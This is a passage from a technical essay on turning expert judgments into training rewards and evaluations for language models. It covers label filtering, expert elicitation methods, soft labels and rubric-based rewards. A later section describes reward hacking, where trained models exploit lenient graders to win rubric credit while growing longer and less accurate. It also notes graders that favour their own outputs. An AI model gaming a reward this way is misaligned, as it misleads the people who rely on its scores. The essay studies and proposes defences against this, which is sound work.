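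The gap between 60% and 77% doesn't mean that a researcher working alone would beat the model, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models hadn't. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, though on a much less selective set of pairs.

### The price of filtering

Filtering raises agreement partly by removing the hard cases. Four researchers each compared three pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, making about 540 judgments in total. Only 19 of these passed both filters.

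The filters may have removed the pairs that matter most. A research manager needs more help choosing between two good proposals that compete for the same money than rejecting a plainly weak one, and experts are likely to score two good proposals within a point of each other. A high score on the pairs that remain is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle such choices. The filters probably also removed many of the disagreements about forecasts and priorities, so a model could do well on the remaining pairs without learning that the field is divided.

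Filtering by confidence also gives more influence to people who are often confident. One researcher set 38 of the 92 final labels, and would have set 110 of the 166 without the limit on appearances. Four of the ten researchers set none. A project can reduce this problem by limiting how many labels each expert contributes, or by comparing each expert's confidence with their usual level.

Measuring how much information the discarded judgments contain is easier when the right answers are known. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online read debates between two copies of an AI model on scientific topics unfamiliar to the readers, then chose the statement they thought was true. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were right. Keeping only those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised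 accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the judgments.

It follows that the discarded judgments were right about 56% of the time. Take 1,000 judgments and the rough measure of value used to compare formats, n × (2a − 1)², with accuracy in place of agreement:

| What the project does | Rough value |
|---|---|
| Counts all 1,000 judgments equally | 51 |
| Keeps only the 276 confident ones | 69 |
| Keeps all, but gives the uncertain ones a quarter of the weight | 80 |

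Discarding uncertain judgments is better than counting them equally, but giving them less weight is better still if they are somewhat more accurate than chance. In TASTE, the weak- and medium-confidence judgments after discussion were not, so keeping them at a lower weight would have added little. A pilot can show whether a project's uncertain judgments are accurate enough to keep.

It makes sense for a team building an evaluation set to keep contested items in a separate file with everyone's ratings. The team can then report results on clear and contested items separately. For contested items, it can check whether a model expresses the same doubt that experts do, instead of marking the model's answers right or wrong.

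### Delphi, IDEA and small groups

Researchers were trying to get reliable answers from disagreeing experts long before language models existed. The best-known method, Delphi, comes from the RAND Corporation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes sending experts a series of questionnaires and reporting the group's opinions back to them between rounds.

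Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method: nobody learns who gave which opinion, the feedback is controlled and usually consists of statistical summaries, and the final answer is a statistic such as the median. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has four rounds, and anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers must defend or reconsider it.

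Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation. But under the rule about outliers, only people with unusual answers have to justify them. Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge strongly over the rounds. This might happen because the outliers were wrong, or because they get tired of defending their answers every round.

The IDEA protocol keeps the repeated private estimates but adds discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish a survey would find:

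1. Each of 76 participants privately gave a best estimate with lower and upper bounds.
2. A facilitator showed each of eight groups its members' estimates under code names.
3. The groups discussed their reasons by email for ten days, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They did not try to reach a consensus.
4. Participants privately gave a second estimate.
5. The researchers averaged the second estimates.

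Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the corrections were simple. One participant rechecked the data and changed an estimate of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Another had been wrong about where the reef was.

Hemming and colleagues found little evidence that participants gave in to the group. The typical participant changed only three of their 13 best estimates. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement in participants' estimates might have come from simply reconsidering them. Group averages improved less than individual estimates did, because only one or two members of a group changed their estimate for any one question.

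Two other findings are relevant to deciding whom to trust when experts disagree. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 80% of the time. Men's ranges contained it 61% of the time, and women's 81%. If experts in other fields differ in this way, a filter that keeps only confident judgments will tend to keep men's judgments.

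Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) provide the missing control in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each question. Then everyone answered all eight again alone.

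Averaging the answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 individuals. Having a second try hardly mattered, reducing the error by less than 3% on questions the groups hadn't discussed. No simple rule for combining the members' first answers, such as following the most confident person, explained how accurate the groups were. In a later laboratory version, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

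In the earlier formula for a crowd's error, averaging 1,400 people removes nearly all the individual noise but leaves the shared error. The groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, so discussion removed some of the error that averaging can't. If most people in a group guess too low, one person who remembers a useful fact can correct the rest.

All this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, where a good argument or a remembered fact can show that someone is wrong. In a dispute about which story has the better ending, discussion may only show who is more persuasive. Even so, researchers use similar methods for questions without a clear answer. The *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used IDEA to have 33 experts score emerging issues they had proposed themselves, and *Reimagining peer review as an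 expert elicitation process* recommends it for judging research papers. TASTE's method resembles IDEA, but its researchers talked in pairs and knew whose opinion they were hearing.

### When discussion produces conformity

People who hear one another's judgments often move towards the most common one. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that this can make a biased crowd appear to agree on an answer that is far from the truth. A junior lawyer may also defer to a partner without being persuaded.

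Conformity reduces the number of independent opinions a project gets for its money. Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance V, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. Then:

variance of their average = V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With four independent experts, r is zero and the variance is 0.25V. If all four talk together and their errors end up with a correlation of 0.6, the variance rises to 0.70V, compared with V for a single expert. If they talk in two separate pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and none between pairs, it is 0.40V. Discussion can still be worthwhile if it improves the experts' individual judgments enough to make up for the lost independence. In this example, it would have to cut each expert's error variance by 64% in the group of four and by 38% in the pairs. Discussion would also help if it removed error that all the experts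 share, which the formula leaves out.

Navajas and colleagues found that discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but pushed the groups' answers further apart. Averaging across groups then cancels much of the difference. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers. This supports using several small groups that don't talk to each other.

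The same effect might explain why agreement between TASTE's pairs fell after discussion. If discussion led each pair to its own view, partners would agree more with each other and less with the other pair. Agreement within a group after discussion is therefore poor evidence of a shared standard, and a project should measure agreement between groups.

Discussion doesn't always improve accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of two to four people spent three to ten minutes discussing a debate they had read, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Independent votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%, the highest human result. Unlike in the Eiffel Tower groups, everyone in a group had read the same debate, so members had little new information to give each other. If that explains the result, discussion should help most when experts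 have read different things or may have misread something, and least when they value different things.

Requiring consensus seems riskier than allowing people to disagree, though Carro and colleagues tested this only with language models, using panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the judges didn't have to agree, the judge in the minority switched sides 25% of the time. When they had to agree, it switched 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Experts may behave differently from copies of one model, but the result is relevant to projects that use panels of model graders.

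A project has to keep the experts' independent first ratings, even if they later change their scores. It needs these to tell whether discussion corrected errors or only produced agreement, and to check whether people mostly moved towards the most senior member of the group or the same person always gave way. It can also ask for a short reason with each change, such as "I misread it", "I didn't know that" or "you convinced me". LMCA's raters could change a score only for reasons related to the argument, and a similar rule would suit most projects. The second rating should be private, so that an expert can admit to being unconvinced.

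### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think it is often a mistake to look for one right label. They believe that people with different backgrounds can make different but equally valid judgments, and that datasets should preserve these different judgments. This view is known as perspectivism.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that projects often create the consensus they report. Crowd annotators learn that unusual answers can cost them pay, so they give the answer they think the client expects. In one example, students and members of vulnerable communities in Chicago labelled Twitter posts by people from those communities, and the students labelled fewer posts as aggressive. A majority vote among the students would have hidden this difference, and a high agreement rate would have made the labels look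 good.

If a project publishes only the majority label, later researchers can't recover how its annotators disagreed. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, found 103 datasets about argument quality, on which thoughtful people often differ. Only 24 included each annotator's own labels, and 45 gave no information about who the annotators were. The makers of three datasets had excluded annotators who disagreed with the others.

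The main weakness of perspectivism is that mistakes and differences in perspective look the same in the data. If a researcher marks a proposal down because they overlooked a paragraph, keeping that score doesn't preserve anyone's point of view. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that not all disagreement is due to subjectivity. In TASTE, about one in six disagreements came from a misreading, and a model trained on the raw scores would have learned from those too.

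One way to tell a real difference of view from noise is to test whether the disagreement lasts. A real difference should remain after the experts reread the item, discuss it and return to it a few weeks later. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, the experts who scored business proposals often failed to repeat their own scores, so part of the difference between any two of them was probably noise. If an expert disagrees with their own earlier scores as often as with a colleague's, a project has little evidence that the two experts hold different views.

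Perspectivism and discussion work well together, as long as the discussion doesn't aim for consensus. Experts can first correct their slips and share what they know, and whatever disagreement is left is worth keeping. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) takes a similar approach by treating ambiguity and genuine disagreement as separate problems with separate remedies.

### Three ways to keep disagreement in the data

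**Soft labels** record how the experts split instead of naming a winner. If three of four lawyers prefer draft A, the label is 0.75. With p as the probability that the reward model gives to A, the training penalty becomes:

penalty = −(0.75 × ln p + 0.25 × ln(1 − p))

With a soft label, the penalty is smallest when p is 0.75, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means that A scores 1.1 points higher than B. With a plain majority label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training treats the pair as if the lawyers had been unanimous. Soft labels need no extra data. Putting all four votes into the training set as separate pairs has the same effect, which is another reason to keep the individual votes.

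Small panels make soft labels unreliable. If a profession is evenly split and four of its members vote independently, they will vote 3–1 or 4–0 in 10 cases out of 16. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns a 3–1 split into 0.67 and a 4–0 split into 0.83. A soft label also can't show whether the dissenter in a 3–1 split made a slip or belongs to a different school of thought, so it is best to use votes taken after discussion.

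**One model per school of thought** makes sense when experts fall into a few stable camps. Suppose one group of lawyers likes short letters with a single recommendation, and another likes letters that analyse every option. They score three letters out of 10:

| Letter | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one recommendation | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Medium length, some analysis | 6 | 6 | 6 |
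| Long, every option | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

A reward model trained on the average would score the medium letter highest, though neither group thinks it is best. That may be a reasonable compromise when the reader is unknown. But if the client can say which kind of letter they want, two reward models would serve them better.

Training a separate model for each school of experts gives each model only part of the data, and the schools may not be real. Almost any ten experts can be divided into two groups that agree more internally than with each other, even if the experts differ only by random error. A fair test is to recruit another expert from one of the schools and see whether that school's model predicts their choices better than a model trained on everyone. If it doesn't, the project should combine the data again. The test requires knowing something about each expert's background, which many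 datasets don't record.

**Separate labels for each rater** avoid having to define schools. Munir and colleagues describe models that take account of who gave each label. In a simple version, the predicted score has two parts:

score from expert i = shared quality + adjustment for expert i

Training keeps each expert's adjustment small unless that expert's labels justify a large one, so the model relies mostly on the shared part for experts who have rated few items. The experts need to rate some of the same items so that the project can estimate the two parts separately. The model can then predict how each expert would score a new response, and the project can send the response to people if the predictions differ widely.

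Such a model may learn an expert's superficial habits. Baig and colleagues gave language models examples of each researcher's past scores and comments, along with the instructions the researchers had used. The examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a researcher tended to like. One model described a researcher as a conservative scorer whose marks clustered at 3. That description may help predict the researcher's next score, but it doesn't capture what the researcher thinks makes a proposal good.

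## Turning a small expert dataset into a training reward

Experts supply hundreds or thousands of judgments, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model writes during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled 16 responses to each, so one pass through the questions required about 320,000 scores. At $25 a judgment, expert scoring would cost about $8 million. Experts also couldn't score the responses in advance, because the model doesn't write them until training.

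Which judgments are useful depends partly on what training does with the scores. Gunjal and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response only with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 responses meet a criterion, or all fail it, the model learns nothing from that criterion. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, on which most answers earned the same points, would therefore have made a poor reward even with a perfect grader. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. If 16 equally good responses get different scores only because of grading errors, training treats those errors as real differences in quality.

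### From judgments to scores

One option is to fit a reward model to the experts' preference pairs. The team sets aside some prompts, trains on the pairs from the rest, and checks how often the reward model picks the expert's choice on the prompts set aside. If it does well enough, it scores every sampled response. Running it takes little compute, and nobody has to put the standard into words. Apple's team improved a model this way with pairs made from only 181 sketches.

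A reward model learns which responses the experts preferred, but not why. With few pairs, it may learn whatever feature happens to separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones, such as length. It also learns from responses that the language model wrote before training. As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score writing unlike anything the experts saw. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work finding that, as a result, raising the reward model's score past a certain point lowers the score from a more reliable reward model.

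Experts can instead write a rubric for a model grader to apply. The reward then omits whatever the experts didn't write down and includes the grader's errors in interpreting the criteria.

The experts' judgments can also serve as an answer key for a grader. The team puts some of them into the grader's prompt as examples, or trains the grader on them, and revises the instructions until the grader's verdicts match the experts'. It then measures agreement once on judgments it held out. If the grader agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with one another, the team uses it to label everything else. But where the examples don't settle a case, the label reflects the grader's own preferences, and the labels don't show where this happened.

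Agreement figures for such graders can overstate how closely they match expert judgment. In *R2-Write* (2026), a study of training models for open-ended writing, three experts reviewed the scores that three model graders had given in 100 cases, and agreed with about 90% of them. But the experts saw each score and the grader's reasoning before giving their own view, and it is much easier to accept a reasonable-looking score than to arrive at the same one independently.

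Projects can combine these methods. A calibrated grader might label 50,000 pairs to train a reward model, which costs less to run than the grader. The reward model reproduces the grader's errors and adds some of its own.

### How per-criterion verdicts become a reward

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers, with about seven or eight criteria per question. Each criterion had one of four labels, and each label had a fixed weight. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. His criteria, slightly shortened, were:

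| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the total requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 units before the dose is adjusted for safety | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
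| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion, and the reward was the weight earned divided by the total weight, which is 5.3 here. A response that recommended all 780 units at once would fail the second, third and last criteria but could still earn 2.7 points, for a score of 0.51. A strict grader would also fail it on the fourth because it never adjusts the dose, lowering the score to 0.38. Either score seems high for an answer that recommends five times the correct dose.

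In the implicit version, GPT-4o-mini was given the whole rubric and produced one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. A grader that considers all the criteria together can recognize that the wrong dose spoils the answer, but its score can't be traced to particular criteria.

The model trained with implicit scores did up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on 1-to-10 scores from a grader without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it did up to 7% better. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

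GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is more convincing because those questions have known answers.

### Rubrics from physicians and rubrics from models

HealthBench comes with physicians' rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with generated ones. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

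| What the reward was based on | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from a grader | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score guided by a generated rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Using the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly below the best generated rubrics, even though the test used criteria from the same physicians and should have favoured theirs. The difference is probably noise. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on what appear to be the same kind of generated rubrics scored 37.2%, so repeating the training could easily move a result by a point.

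The experts still mattered. The generated rubrics did about as well as the physicians' only when the language model had a reference answer to work from, and much of the knowledge in such a rubric comes from that answer. Training a model to imitate expert answers gave just 20.4%. The test rewards completeness, which may have put a model that imitates human-written answers at a disadvantage, but the gap is large. If a project already has good expert answers, turning them into rubrics seems better than training a model to imitate them.

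More recent comparisons suggest that generated rubrics tend to be too general and too lenient. *RubricRAG* (2026) measured how closely generated rubrics resembled human ones on HealthBench and a set of research tasks. Models given only the prompt captured some of the broad intent but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria. Showing them human rubrics for similar prompts helped most. Measuring resemblance can underestimate how useful a generated rubric is, since a good criterion that no physician thought of would count against the model.

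*RUBAS* (2026) compared generated and human-revised rubrics for AI agent safety on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the human reference by 0.115 on average, and the variation among five sets of its rubrics was 0.120 on a similar measure. The average difference therefore looks no larger than the effect of rerunning the model. But rerunning the model produces errors in both directions, while leniency is a shared bias that more rubrics from the same model won't remove.

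An expert can probably contribute more per hour by correcting a generated rubric than by writing one from scratch, as long as they judge some responses before seeing the rubric. Otherwise they may only edit the criteria it lists and not notice any that are missing.

Whether rubrics are better than reward models trained on preferences is much less clear. Gunjal and colleagues point out that preference-trained reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length, but they compared their rubrics with graders and imitation, not with such a reward model. A fair test, which nobody seems to have run, would give the same experts the same number of hours to produce either preference pairs or rubrics, then ask other experts to judge the two trained models.

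The two can be combined, and so can rubrics and automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one project in which using checkable answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. A law firm could similarly look up every cited case in a database and use the grader to judge the advice.

### What model graders get wrong

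A grader's mistakes matter most when they are mostly in the same direction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
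| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weaker graders mostly erred by giving credit the panel would have refused. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrongly credited nearly one in five science criteria. Weak graders remain popular because they are cheap to run.

Models used as graders may also favour their own responses. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could worsen it. If a model with this bias graded its own training responses alongside expert ones, its scores could steer training away from the experts' responses.

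A preference for machine work isn't always a mistake, though. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper about feedback on unpublished research. An AI judge mostly preferred the AI-written reviews to those from well-paid experts, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which was which. To tell bias from good judgment, a project needs experts to judge some of the same pairs blind. Using a grader from a different company than the model in training is sensible, but it only helps with biases the two models don't share.

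### Citations as a source of free judgments

Some professions have recorded judgments for decades without anyone paying annotators. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations, which they treat as a research community's judgment of which ideas are worth building on. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They trained models to read the titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

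Their best judge, built on an open model with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders. GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, scored 81.6%. A one-point gap on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, so the training brought a fairly small open model level with a leading one, but not clearly ahead. The test had no human panel. The pairs were also easier than most real choices because the two papers in each pair differed greatly in citations. TASTE's filters similarly left pairs that differed clearly in quality.

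Several checks suggest that the judge learned more than which names or topics are popular. It scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training period. Training also improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same faculty member or had closely matching topics.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train models that propose research ideas. Scoring one idea in isolation is hard, so the model wrote several ideas for each starting paper and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The larger trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three strong models.

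Citation training accounts for only part of that improvement. A model trained with rewards from the judge's original model, which had no citation training, still won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on the 720,000 pairs raised the win rate by 8.5 percentage points. No person judged the ideas or carried them out.

### Journal decisions

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on where a paper appears and whom its authors know. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that publication decisions record expert judgment better. They turned articles from eight fields into short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. They labeled each pitch by the standing of the journal that published the article, in four tiers from "exceptional" to "limited".

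Models were trained on about 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field and tested on new ones, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, people and leading AI models were also tested on the same 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (4 billion parameters) | 59.2% |
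| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Individual expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Best of 11 untrained leading models | 38.8% |
| Average of those models | 31.1% |

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. They gave only about three ratings per pitch, and the 41.6% figure excludes 31 pitches on which their ratings tied. The juniors gave about 21 ratings per pitch and did no better, so more ratings would probably not have improved the experts' result.

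The test favours the trained models, because it measures knowledge of where the tier boundaries lie as well as judgment. The trained models had seen 4,479 labelled pitches, while the experts and the leading models had to guess how strict to be from a description of the tiers. Six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The experts barely agreed on exact tiers (a kappa of 0.047) but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

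When the task was to pick the better of two pitches, most of the gap disappeared. A trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without the training. The experts didn't do this task, though it would have been the fairest comparison with them.

For a project with a few thousand expert labels, the more useful result is that models did better when trained to give the tier directly, without reasoning. They scored 55% to 59%, compared with 40.3% for reinforcement learning that had the model reason before answering. Gong and colleagues relate this to Polanyi, suggesting that if people can't put a standard into words, a model may also learn it better from examples than from stated reasons. They tested one set-up in one field, so the result is a reason to try both methods. Direct training costs about $10 per field for the smallest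 commercial model.

### Quality or fashion

Both records measure how a field received a piece of work. Reception depends partly on quality, and a result from Tong and colleagues offers some evidence of this. Their citation judge had never trained on reviewers' scores, but 88.5% of the time it picked the paper that reviewers at a machine-learning conference had scored higher. Reviewers read the whole paper, so the judge had evidently learned to recognize something that careful readers value.

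But the same judge also predicted which papers would get more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy. One of its explanations cited publication dates, "citation momentum", and the idea that papers on optimisation algorithms stay relevant longer than papers on making training data. These are sensible grounds for predicting popularity, but weak evidence of either paper's quality.

The two judges also could not tell whether the research was sound, because Tong and colleagues' judge saw only titles and abstracts, and Gong and colleagues removed methods and results from their pitches. An abstract can be just as exciting when the finding is false. At best, these judges estimate how interesting a field will find a question. That estimate is still useful because Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading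 political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

Training could teach a model which phrases or topics go with which journals, so Gong and colleagues can't rule out reliance on surface cues by showing that untrained models do little better than chance. The trained GPT-4.1 had learned something that survives a change of wording, since it fell only from 55.0% to 49.2% when the researchers cut the pitches to short statements. The smallest commercial model mostly hadn't, and it fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

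Standards also change over time. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on pitches from 2025, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers also rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues attribute this to tougher competition for space in journals, but changes in which research topics are popular would also lower accuracy.

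These weaknesses become more serious when the judge supplies a reward. A model trained to score well with the judge will propose ideas like those a field already publishes and cites, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge evidence that reviewers favour incremental work over novel work. A paper that went uncited for ten years and then became widely cited would count as a bad example for most of those ten years. A project could use the public record to teach a judge the basics and reserve its experts' time for pairs where they think the record is wrong.

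### How training exploits a rubric

Training on any reward will produce responses that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent to cheat. Suppose a grader wrongly gives credit for a missing criterion in 5% of responses. In a group of 16, there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) that at least one response gets this undeserved credit. That response gets a higher reward than equally good responses, and training makes whatever caused the grader's error more common.

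Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions with generated rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded others. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected 39% of new credits early on and 65% by the end, so most of the model's apparent late gains came from exploiting the grader's errors. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

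The graders made much the same kinds of error in every run. In about a third of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the grader gave credit when the response met only some of them. In another third, the grader gave credit for something the response never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related claim or merely the right topic. The law firm's criterion that an email "states that the client must object by 14 March" is prone to the last two kinds of error, because a lenient grader might accept "object before the contractual deadline".

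Better graders reduce these errors but do nothing about what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judging overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

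| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required checking the truth of a claim or leaving something out carried 8.6%. An extra paragraph that helps the response meet 1% more of the inclusion criteria therefore raises the reward, even if it also makes the response fail another 10% of the criteria on truth and omission. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

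This evidence is limited because the judges without a rubric were also language models, and no doctor checked whether patients were better off with the shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up once and did not test whether changing the weights would change the outcome. Still, the same models judged the same answers with and without the rubric, so a general bias against the trained model's style can't explain why the verdict reversed.

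The problem would not have shown up on HealthBench. The trained model's HealthBench score rose throughout the run with GPT-OSS-120B, because physicians' rubrics, like the generated ones, consist mainly of things to include. Physicians do put more weight on things to avoid (22.5%) than the generated rubrics do, which may be one thing experts add.

### Remedies

The obvious fix, adding penalties, depends on knowing what to penalise. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect the generated pitfalls were too vague, since anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes experience. Experts could write better ones after reading the model's outputs partway through training.

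Some methods update the criteria during training by having a language model compare pairs of responses and turn the differences into new criteria. For example, if emails to clients have started to list every date in the contract, a new criterion can penalise irrelevant dates. A fixed rubric can't cover such habits in advance, because they appear only once the model being trained has begun to exploit the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating the criteria as a next step, though they didn't try it. Scores from before and after an update aren't comparable, just as when people revise their criteria while grading.

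*RubricArmor* tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. It probably helps less against general habits such as writing more, which raise the reward whichever criteria remain.

Stopping training early is simpler. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward kept rising to the end, so a team watching only the reward would have kept training.

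They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write ten responses to each question with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more of the rubric the model has absorbed. This measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can't detect a bad rubric, though, because a model can absorb a bad rubric just as thoroughly.

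Small expert datasets reach this point quickly. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, spending about $12 on grading. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the best version scored 0.795, up from 0.756, but it was chosen using those same prompts, so the true gain was probably smaller.

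A team can also test its checks for reward hacking by deliberately biasing its grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases to see when a model in training began to exploit them, and tried an AI agent that looks for that moment in the training logs. A project could do the same on a small scale, for instance by telling its grader to favour confident answers, and see whether its checks catch the change before relying on them to detect unplanned biases.

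## Checking the data and the trained model

Many of the faults described so far show up in the labels, so a project team can look for them before paying for a training run. The team can test whether other experts agree with the labels, whether the same expert gives the same labels again, whether surface features predict the labels, and whether the labels depend on display order. After training, people need to evaluate the model, because it can pass every automatic check and still have become worse.

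### Agreement with held-out experts

A held-out expert tests the labels but never contributes to them. The project should set aside two or three such experts from the start, preferably from different workplaces or schools than the labellers. These experts judge a random sample of the labelled pairs without seeing the labels.

Held-out experts should agree with good labels about as often as they agree with one another. If they agree with one another on 70% of pairs and with the labels on 69%, the labels are about as good as another expert's opinion. If they agree with the labels on only 58%, the labels reflect some other standard, perhaps a bias that the annotators share. If the experts agree with one another on only about half the pairs, they have no shared standard for these items, so the comparison can't show whether the labels are good.

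A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If two experts each pick the better response 87% of the time and err independently, they agree on 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²). A model that always picked the better response would match each expert 87% of the time. TASTE's estimated agreement is also 77%, so a model could in principle score well above that.

Some of its labels are still doubtful. Baig and colleagues found that most held-out ratings supported the label on 63 of the 92 pairs and contradicted it on 16. The rest were split or showed no clear preference. A project that finds such pairs should have another expert review them before training or testing on them.

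### Asking the same expert again

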